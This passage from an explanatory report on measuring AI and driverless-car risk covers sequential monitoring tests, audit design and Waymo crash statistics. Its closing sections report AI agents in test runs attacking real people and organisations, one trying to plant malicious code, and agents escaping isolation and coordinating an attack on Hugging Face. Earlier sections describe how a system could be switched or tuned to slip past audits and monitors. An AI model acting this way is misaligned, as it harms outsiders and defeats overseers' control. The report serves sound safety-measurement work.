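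CENTRY's forecasts average over the possible hidden states but use a single fitted value for each parameter. In such a model, a small error in one of those values can change the estimated risk a lot. Suppose a state starts at a known value of 0, b is 0, Q is 0.01 and the bound is 1. After 12 steps, the chance of being beyond the bound is 0.19% if a is 1, but only 0.0003% if a is 0.9. This example does not show that CENTRY's own estimates are too low.

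The main guarantee allows for errors in the estimated breach probabilities. In the earlier example of a 99% guarantee over 12 weekly steps, dividing the allowed risk equally limits each breach probability to about 0.028%. The guarantee holds if every estimate, plus the largest amount by which it might be too low, is within this limit. It does not assume the risks are independent, because it adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them.

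The size of the error is hard to know. Even if the estimates were all zero, an operator would have to show that the true probabilities were below 0.028%. Under the 3/n rule, this takes about 10,800 independent outcomes without a breach, from situations similar enough to the one in the forecast.

*CENTRY* also offers a long-run guarantee about the ratings, but not about the true risks. Suppose that at each step, on average, interventions remove a share α of the squared amount by which the ratings exceed their limits, and new disturbances add at most ε. In the long run, the average squared excess is then at most ε/α. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.01, equivalent to one rating being 0.1 over its limit. A system whose ratings stayed low while its true risk rose would satisfy the same condition. To assess the true risk, an operator would also need to know how often the ratings miss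 a breach.

The paper states that its stronger assumptions, including calibrated probabilities and effective interventions, must be established for each deployment. Its proofs show what follows if those assumptions hold.

### RiskGate: predicting the time to a breach

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose RiskGate, software that decides whether an AI agent may take each action. It estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly, S, and an upper limit on the risk that nobody can observe directly, B. The agent may act only if

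S ≥ B + ε

where ε is a safety margin. B is the sum of three estimates, for changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and risks that appear only in a sequence of actions. One example of the last kind is a series of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, which may be fraud even though each transfer looks normal.

A risk that no estimator detects adds nothing to B, so the rule treats it as zero. Marín and Chaudhary conjecture that the three terms cover the documented failures of agents, but acknowledge that some forms of deceptive behaviour may need further terms.

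They intend B to err on the high side, accepting some false alarms to avoid missing real dangers, but one of their settings seems to do the opposite. The part of the software that adjusts alarm thresholds receives a penalty of 2 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative. If these terms have their usual meanings and no other penalties count, raising an alarm is worthwhile only when the chance of a real problem exceeds two in three.

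RiskGate also combines its estimates into an index between −1 and +1 and predicts when the index will reach its limit by extending the current trend in a straight line. If the index were 0.4 above the limit and falling by 0.02 per action, RiskGate would predict that it reaches the limit in 20 actions. If the rate of decline also grew by 0.002 with each action, the index would reach the limit after about 12 actions.

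A single predicted time leaves out chance variation, even when the average trend is straight. Suppose the index in this example also moves randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per action. If we model it as a continuous random walk with a steady trend, the average time to the limit is still 20 actions. But the index has a 68% chance of reaching the limit sooner than that, and a 41% chance of reaching it within 10 actions. An operator who planned to step in after 15 actions would often be too late.

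This example does not show that RiskGate's predictions are overconfident, since its real trends and random variation may be quite different. Marín and Chaudhary describe the predicted time as conservative if the average path is locally straight, and they include a check for when it is not. They leave a formal analysis of the random time to a breach for future work. That time could vary widely in practice. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which performance began to decline after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114.

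They also prove that RiskGate's automatic controller always has a permitted action available. This follows directly from the design, which always permits shutting the agent down. They have not yet tested the separate hypothesis that the agent can stay within its limits without a shutdown.

The evidence for RiskGate so far is a comparison of its design with published lists of agent failures and a mathematical walk-through of two attack scenarios. Marín and Chaudhary have written the software but leave quantitative evaluation to later work, so no one has yet measured the error in its predicted times.

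## Monitoring a deployed system between audits

RiskGate and CENTRY infer risk from a model of the system. An operator can also measure failures directly by having people label a random sample of real conversations, and raise an alarm when failures become too common. This could reveal a breach months before the next audit, but applying the usual statistical rules every week gives too many false alarms.

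### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true failure rate if the operator calculates it once. Each recalculation as data accumulate can also miss, so with ten equally spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%. With 100 checks, or about two years of weekly monitoring, it is about 37%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who watches a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

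The operator could plan for 100 checks and use a 99.95% interval at each, which keeps the total chance of a miss below 5%. That guarantee ends after the hundredth check, but the system may stay in use much longer.

### A test that is valid at every moment

A running likelihood ratio avoids the problem. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 0.1%, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 0.3%. The ratio starts at 1 and changes with each labelled case:

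- after a failure, multiply by 0.003/0.001 = 3
- after a case without a failure, multiply by 0.997/0.999 ≈ 0.998

The ratio measures how many times more probable the results so far are if the failure rate is 0.3% than if it is 0.1%. The operator raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. Three failures in the first 150 cases are enough to trigger it, as are four in the first 700 or five in the first 1,250.

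If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997/0.999) = 1

The ratio then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, because otherwise the gambler would gain money on average and the game would not be fair. This result, known as Ville's inequality, limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% over the system's whole lifetime, however often the operator looks. If the true rate is below 0.1%, the game is unfavourable to the gambler and a false alarm is even less likely. The guarantee requires a random sample of cases and correct labels, so grader error can undermine it.

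### How long the alarm takes

When the true rate is 0.3%, the natural logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

0.003 × 1.0986 − 0.997 × 0.0020 ≈ 0.0013

per labelled case. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0, so the alarm takes about 3.0/0.0013, or 2,300 labelled cases. The exact average is nearer 2,600, because the last failure usually carries the ratio past 20. If people label 1% of uses, 2,300 labelled cases correspond to 230,000 uses, during which the system produces about 700 failures.

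The delay is shorter when the breach is larger. At a true rate of 1%, the same alarm takes only about 330 labelled cases. At 0.15%, which is still above the permitted rate, the ratio tends to fall, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 36%. The delay grows as the permitted rate shrinks. If the permitted rate is one in 100,000, detecting a true rate three times as high takes about 230,000 labelled cases, or 23 million uses if people label 1% of uses.

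A long period of good behaviour makes the alarm slower. If the rate stays at 0.1% for 20,000 labelled cases and then triples, the ratio will have fallen so far that it needs about 16,000 more cases to reach 20. Restarting the ratio at 1 would remove the delay, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues instead use a weighted average of ratios that start at different times. If the operator weights 50 starting times equally and one of them coincides with the change, the ratio that starts then has to grow 1,000-fold to bring the average to 20 on its own. This takes about 5,300 cases instead of 16,000, and the 5% limit on false alarms still holds.

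### Monitoring when the data change

Podkopaev and Ramdas brought tests of this kind to deployed models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022). Their monitor compares the average failure rate since release with the rate measured beforehand. It raises an alarm when

lower limit on the average since release > upper limit on the earlier rate + tolerance

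The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true average. The probability of any false alarm over the system's lifetime is at most the sum of the two limits' error probabilities.

Uncertainty about the earlier failure rate can hide a real change. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, puts the upper limit √(ln(1/δ)/2n) above the measured rate, where n is the number of cases and δ the error probability. With 1,000 cases and δ at 5%, that margin is 3.9 percentage points, far more than a failure rate of 0.1%. Formulas that give tighter limits for rare failures also need many cases. The average rate since release is slow to reflect a change. If the rate is 0.1% for nine months and then 0.3% for three, the average for the year is only 0.15%.

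Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current rate instead of the average. After each case, their monitor multiplies its running total by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is the loss (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), ε is the permitted rate and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at about 2, this is the likelihood ratio from the earlier example. The monitor chooses λ from past results, so the operator doesn't need to guess how large the breach will be. The false-alarm limit holds however the data shift, and even if successive cases depend on one another.

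Timans and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of data, with a permitted error rate of 10% and a false-alarm limit of 10%. In one experiment, a model had to recognise images unlike those in its training data, and the share of such images rose by 5 percentage points at regular intervals. The others used satellite images taken years after the training images and sensor readings from a naval turbine as it wore down. Comparing the average error with the limit raised alarms quickly, but too many were false. The betting methods kept false alarms within the limit but took longer to react. Among them, the version that multiplies its bets had the shortest delays on the satellite and turbine data.

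In their analysis, the delay is longer when the shift comes late and shorter when the violation is large. The false-alarm limit applies separately to each monitored decision threshold, so an operator who watches many thresholds at once should expect more false alarms overall.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

People's labels are expensive, while a grader model can label every conversation cheaply but makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the human labels to correct the model's. In its simplest form, their estimate is

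failure rate ≈ model's rate on the unlabelled cases + (human rate − model's rate on the labelled cases)

Suppose the grader model flags 0.5% of 100,000 unlabelled conversations. On 1,000 others, people find failures in 0.3% and the grader flags 0.6%, so the grader overcounts by 0.3 percentage points. Subtracting that from 0.5% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.2%. This estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, because the human labels measure the grader's bias. The method then feeds these estimates into the monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced.

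In the experiments, each time step supplied one case labelled by a human and 15 labelled by a model. The table shows, in time steps, when the true average passed the permitted level and when each monitor detected this.

| Task | Level exceeded | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Answering questions that became harder | 280 | 530 | 500 |

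Adding the model labels shortened the delay by 20% on the images and 12% on the questions. Alarms came earlier with a better grader. When the method adjusted how much it relied on the grader based on past results, the average alarm time in the question task was about 509 steps with a small open model as grader and 450 with GPT-4.1. False alarms in that task stayed below the 15% target throughout. Zhang and colleagues mostly allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

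When failures are rare, how much a grader reduces the need for human labels depends on its mistakes. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.3% and model labels are plentiful. A grader that catches half the failures and raises no false alarms would halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. If it also wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, the reduction falls to about 30%, even with the best weighting of its labels. The example that needed 2,300 human labels would still need well over a thousand.

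### What unlabelled signals cannot reveal

Some monitors use no human labels after release. They track the inputs, the outputs or the model's uncertainty, and treat a change in any of these as a sign of trouble.

Such a monitor cannot detect that different inputs now lead to failures if everything it observes stays the same. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about refunds and the law changes on 1 March. Users ask the same questions, and the chatbot gives the same answers with the same confidence, but many of the answers are now wrong. The monitor receives the same data as if the law had not changed, so it is no more likely to raise an alarm. If its false alarm rate is limited to 5%, it has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm after the change, however much unlabelled data it receives.

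Monitoring without labels therefore depends on an assumption that connects the visible signal to failures. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, state theirs explicitly. They studied classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to new data, and used the classifier's uncertainty as the signal. For simple right-or-wrong errors, their lower limit on the average error rate is essentially

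share of outputs flagged as uncertain since release − share flagged wrongly before release

If the signal wrongly flagged 4% of outputs before release and has flagged 12% since, the error rate since release is at least 8%. This holds only if the share of false flags has not grown by more than the share of errors that the signal misses. An influx of unfamiliar but easy questions could break that condition and cause a false alarm, and the operator would need labels to find out. This lower bound can also be too low to be useful. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, the method raised no alarm.

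Unlabelled monitoring works better when failures come with a visible change in the traffic. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested such monitoring on Llama-Guard-3, a model that decides whether to block a chatbot's exchanges. They trained small statistical models to estimate the chance that each decision was wrong from the classifier's internal activity. They then used a sequential test to check for a lasting rise in likely errors.

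After 2,000 ordinary exchanges, the researchers introduced a category of harm that was absent from the small models' training, and steadily raised its share of traffic from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 exchanges. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories. The new category's median share of traffic at the alarm was 11.5%, a level reached about 7,300 exchanges after its introduction. About 420 of those exchanges were from the new category.

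In a separate trial, the researchers responded to alarms by labelling new exchanges and retraining the small models. This restored performance nearly to its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases within the labelling budget, and in 87 when they could label as much of the available data as they needed. The remaining cases would require retraining the classifier itself. The labels came from another language model applying a written policy, so the trial mainly measures agreement with that model. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that their monitor can miss a change that leaves its counts of likely errors the same.

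### Auditors who choose their next case

A random sample wastes labels if failures are concentrated in one kind of use. An auditor who notices two errors about chemistry would naturally want to test more chemistry questions, but ordinary tests require a sampling plan fixed in advance. With a running ratio, the auditor can choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any time, because the bet on the next case is still fair if the system meets its standard for every large enough group of cases.

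Zhou and colleagues tested this approach on science questions from GPQA, with 100 simulated audits in each setting. They gave some simulated systems a weakness in chemistry and defined a failure as poor accuracy on any group that makes up at least 5% of cases. Audits that used earlier results to choose the next cases found the weakness much more often than audits with a fixed plan. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could need only 15 to 25 cases. No method reported a weakness in the system that had none.

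They also audited a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditor's program was not given the categories, but it still concentrated on the inaccurate ones. If the required accuracy is 83% and the true accuracy is 58%, a running ratio reaches 20 after roughly 20 cases, over 100 times faster than in the earlier example, because errors are much more common. An auditor cannot match that speed by choosing cases well if the harmful output is rare in every group the auditor can identify.

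Passing an adaptive audit is harder to interpret than failing one. The fixed-plan auditors often passed systems with a weakness because they had not found it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows that the system is sound only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness. They also prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has tested a number of cases set in advance.

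### Random audits of shipped changes

Developers often test a change offline and, if it scores well enough, release it without an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that skipping the A/B test removes the evidence needed to check the decision. Developers then measure outcomes only for changes with middling scores, which still go to an A/B test. If high scores stop predicting real improvements, the results of these remaining tests can stay the same. Schultzberg proves that the data are then compatible with any share of the released changes being harmful, from none to all.

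The developer can remedy this by sending a random fraction of the high-scoring changes to an A/B test anyway. Suppose the developer accepts that 10% of released changes do harm and wants to detect a rise to 30%. A running ratio takes about 20 audited changes to reach 20, even if every A/B test correctly shows whether the change was harmful. If the developer audits one released change in ten, it will have released about 200 changes by then, about 60 of them harmful. Auditing half of the released changes would reduce the total released to about 40.

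Schultzberg tried the release rule on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how informative each headline was, and the real outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rule therefore required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, and sent every headline to an A/B test. This was the right response to a poor predictor, but it left no released changes to audit, so the trial could not test how well random audits work.

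### Adapting to the audit schedule

An operator who knows the date of an audit can restore a safer version just before it. Random dates make this harder. If an auditor has a 10% chance of visiting in any week, a breach that lasts four weeks has a 34% chance of coinciding with a visit. But if the operator gets a week's notice and can switch versions in that time, random dates help little. The operator can't prepare for an audit that samples conversations after the system has answered them, as in deVadoss's proposal for secret audits.

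An operator can also exploit a monitor's reliance on past results. In the earlier example, 20,000 labelled cases at the permitted failure rate pushed the ratio so low that the system could then fail at three times that rate for about 16,000 more labelled cases before the monitor raised an alarm. If 1% of uses are labelled, that is 1.6 million uses. The 5% limit on false alarms would still hold. Starting new ratios at regular intervals and hiding the ratio's current value from the operator both reduce this advantage.

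People can also adapt to a release rule without intending to deceive anyone. In Schultzberg's main illustration, changes that score exactly at the release threshold have a 10% chance of doing no good or causing harm, but the average among all released changes is 4.9%. If developers keep adjusting each change until it just passes, most releases will be near the threshold and the average will move towards 10%. Schultzberg warns that this can use up the rule's safety margin.

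### From few false alarms to a probability of safety

The 5% limit is the probability of an alarm if the system is safe. Users want the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on the assessor's prior view. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.3%. The table shows how little the assessor's 90% probability changes at first if the monitor raises no alarm and the failure rate is constant.

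| Labelled cases | Uses, if people label 1% | Chance of no alarm at a rate of 0.3% | Probability that the rate is 0.1%, given no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 77% | 92% |
| 2,300 | 230,000 | 40% | 96% |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 12% | 99% |

The probability of a breach after an alarm depends on the assessor's starting estimate and can be well below 95%. At a ratio of 20, the assessor's odds of a breach rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. An assessor who started out 99% sure that the system was safe would put the probability of a breach at only 17%.

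The ratio is more informative than whether the monitor has raised an alarm. After 1,000 labelled cases with no failures, the ratio is 0.13, and the assessor who began 90% sure that the failure rate is 0.1% should now be 98.5% sure. With four failures, the ratio is about 11 and the probability falls to 45%, although the monitor may still not have raised an alarm. Operators who publish only their alarms leave this information out.

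These probabilities hold only if the failure rate has not changed since monitoring began. Timans and colleagues note that if the rate is constant, an operator can reverse the bet and validly collect evidence that the rate is below its limit. For a limit of 0.1%, this takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, in line with the 3/n rule. If the rate can drift, past evidence of safety does not show that the system is safe now, and Timans and colleagues offer no guarantee for that case. An assessor who is 98.5% sure after the last labelled case, and thinks there is a 2% chance that an update has since tripled the rate, should be only about 96.5% sure that the system is within its bound now.

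## Operating records of driverless cars and AI agents

Driverless taxis have carried the public for several years. One company, Waymo, publishes both its crashes and its mileage, so anyone can calculate a failure rate and compare it with a limit. Reports about AI agents usually describe failures but not how often agents ran without incident.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the one behind the 3/n rule, with miles in place of tests:

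−ln(0.05)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the study, reports that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

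A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and even cars with a fifth of the human death rate have a 45% chance of at least one death in the first 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Testing the injury rate takes far less driving because injuries are more common than deaths. American drivers had about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

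Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Strigini notes in a mailing-list exchange, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), that their calculation also assumes that neither the car nor how people use it changes. Driverless cars receive regular software updates and move into new cities, so this assumption rarely holds for long.

### Waymo's record by severity

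By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The table compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts and 95% intervals are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Severity | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
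|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The record is large enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers, at least on the streets where Waymo drives. Crashes with serious injuries are also much rarer, but their rate is uncertain, with the upper end of the interval 14 times the lower end. Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and leaves a case as "unknown" if the report has not arrived. Three more serious-injury cases would double the count, but the upper end of the interval would still be 77% below the human rate.

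Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. That rate is also a poor match for city taxis because it includes rural roads and freeways across the country.

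A perfect record in one city can also be weak evidence of safety. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where it has driven 67 million miles. Human drivers would have had about ten over that distance, so the Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

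Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. That rate was based on only about three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2. By January 2025 the cars had driven 56.7 million miles, enough for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) to find statistically significant reductions at all three severities. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, at 96% (interval 87–99%).

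If nothing changed, Waymo's next 100 million miles would bring about 67 injury crashes, with a 95% prediction range of roughly 50 to 87. This range accounts for chance and uncertainty about the rate, but not for changes over time.

### The choice of human benchmark

The reduction depends on the human rate as well as Waymo's. Across the five areas, Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust them for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

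Many people do not report their crashes, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two severities, which probably understates its advantage.

Waymo's record counts its own vehicles that crash, so it should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. An average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so using crashes per mile for human drivers would wrongly shrink Waymo's 82% reduction to about 68%.

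The figures for human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so they show whether the cars improve on current driving. A regulator might prefer to compare the cars with an alert driver, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Insurance claims allow one stricter comparison, with people driving newer cars. In a study of 25 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, Waymo's cars had a rate of injury claims 92% lower than all human drivers and 90% lower than people driving newer cars.

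An independent analysis gives a similar result for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. For *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. This was 68% fewer than human drivers had, and Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

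The 68% has an interval of about 59% to 75% from sampling error alone. The researchers also had to judge which crashes were reportable, which adds uncertainty, and they classed only 22% of 736 that way. The comparison is somewhat biased against Waymo, because people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. IIHS used the same federal crash reports and Waymo's own mileage figures, so an error in either would affect both analyses.

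### Pooling miles from different software and routes

Waymo combines its driverless miles across all software versions. More miles narrow the interval, but the result is an average over past versions and does not describe the current one. An older example in Waymo's FAQ gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting those from the later total of 80 leaves about 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved, a bigger drop than chance would normally explain. Better software may be the reason, but the mix of cities also changed, and Waymo sometimes revises its counting methods.

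In this case the pooled rate of 0.29 makes the recent cars look worse than they are. After a bad update, pooling would hide the problem. If new software tripled the rate of injury crashes, there would be about 20 in the next 10 million miles instead of 7, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72, still within its earlier interval.

Waymo's fleet drives enough miles that the rates of more common crashes can be checked on recent miles alone. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a Waymo total of 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the cars covered about 100 million miles in the following six months. At that pace, the fleet drives 10 million miles in less than three weeks. Crashes with serious injuries are too rare to check this way. They happen about once every 90 million miles, or once every five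 months, so an update that tripled their rate could go unnoticed for months.

A change of routes can raise the crash rate even if the software stays the same. If Waymo moved all its driving to Los Angeles, its injury-crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.86 per million miles. This kind of reweighting can't estimate rates for conditions outside the record. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow.

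### Failures without a crash

A car with a low crash rate may still exceed other limits, such as a limit on how often it breaks traffic law. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its stop arms extended, then drove past it. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car's software had sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals, and the worker wrongly answered no. There was no crash, so the rates in the table don't count this incident. The incident also shows that the system being assessed includes the people who assist the cars.

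Waymo issued a software recall to stop its cars passing school buses. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began examining whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the new software (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

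Those incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced the failure rate, because Waymo's cars drove much further after the update and schools that knew of the problem may have watched for it more closely. To measure the effect, an investigator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the update, and how many of those they passed. Mileage is a poor substitute, because cars can drive millions of miles at night or during school holidays without encountering a stopped school bus.

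### Missing denominators and reporting bias

An incident count is the top half of a fraction. The bottom half, its denominator, is the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. Even the count is usually incomplete, because someone has to notice a failure and report it. On average,

reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose users report ten harmful outputs in 100 million conversations. If they report every failure, the failure rate is one in 10 million, but if they report only 1% of failures, it is one in 100,000, a hundred times higher. Either calculation also requires knowing the number of conversations. A period with no reports is weak evidence of safety, since it may mean that the system worked, that few people used it or that nobody was looking for failures.

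US driverless car companies are required to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise, 10 to Zoox and 89 to Waymo, including crashes with a safety driver on board. Zoox's ten crashes would be alarming over one million miles but a very good record over 20 million. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others did not publish their mileage.

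Reporting rules can also make safety appear to change. Until an amendment in 2025, companies had to report trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, so a drop in reports after the amendment would not show that the cars had become safer. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, so comparing raw reports would make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are.

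Some researchers without mileage data compare the types of crash instead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this so that it can cover every company, and acknowledges that the method cannot measure crash rates. A type of crash can make up a larger share of the total even when its rate is lower. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% for human drivers. Waymo still has 48% fewer of these collisions per mile than human drivers do, and their share is high only because other types fell by even more.

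### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs

AI agents have no standard unit of exposure like the mile for driverless cars. Someone could count tasks, hours or individual actions, and the right count depends on whether the limit is stated per task, per hour or per action. Tests at least have a known number of runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

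Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. This overall rate averages very different results from different models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

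The overall share would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5, even if every model had behaved the same way. Counting actions instead of runs would give 19, but AISI describes these actions as clusters of a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained effort by one agent.

The intervals assume independent runs, but these runs were not fully independent because one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. If this dependence halved the effective sample to 5 out of 61, the interval would be about 3% to 18%. The dependence could have had a larger effect than this.

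Even an exact figure for these runs would not measure how often deployed agents fail. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse. Customers cannot buy the models in that configuration. The task was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it appear impossible within the rules. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

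Some of these conditions probably raised the rate, but an assessor cannot get the deployment rate just by scaling it down. The deployment rate is an average over everything people ask agents to do. If one use in 10,000 resembled the test and had the same 8% failure rate, those uses would add 8 failures per million uses. The other uses could add none or many more, and the test provides no data on them. AISI declines to estimate how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

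The result does not directly apply to AISI's own future tests either. AISI is restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress, so the next 122 runs will have different conditions. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. Anything it finds will raise the number of known incidents without any change in how often they occur.

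The same caution applies to the disclosures in summer 2026. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* lists AISI's report alongside accounts of incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Several reports within weeks might mean that the models had become more prone to such actions, that companies were running many more agents, or that each disclosure prompted others to check their logs. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many comparable runs there were in each period and how thoroughly someone examined them.

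### When isolation fails

AISI had chosen to allow internet access, but in another incident that July, agents escaped the isolation meant to contain them. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

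A probability of harm calculated for isolated agents covers only part of the risk. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(isolation holds) × P(harm if it holds) + P(isolation fails) × P(harm if it fails)

Suppose isolation holds in 99.9% of evaluations, and the chance of outside harm is one in 10 million when it holds and 10% when it fails. The overall chance of outside harm is then about one in 10,000, a thousand times the chance when isolation holds. As in the airliner example, nearly all of that risk comes from the cases where isolation fails.

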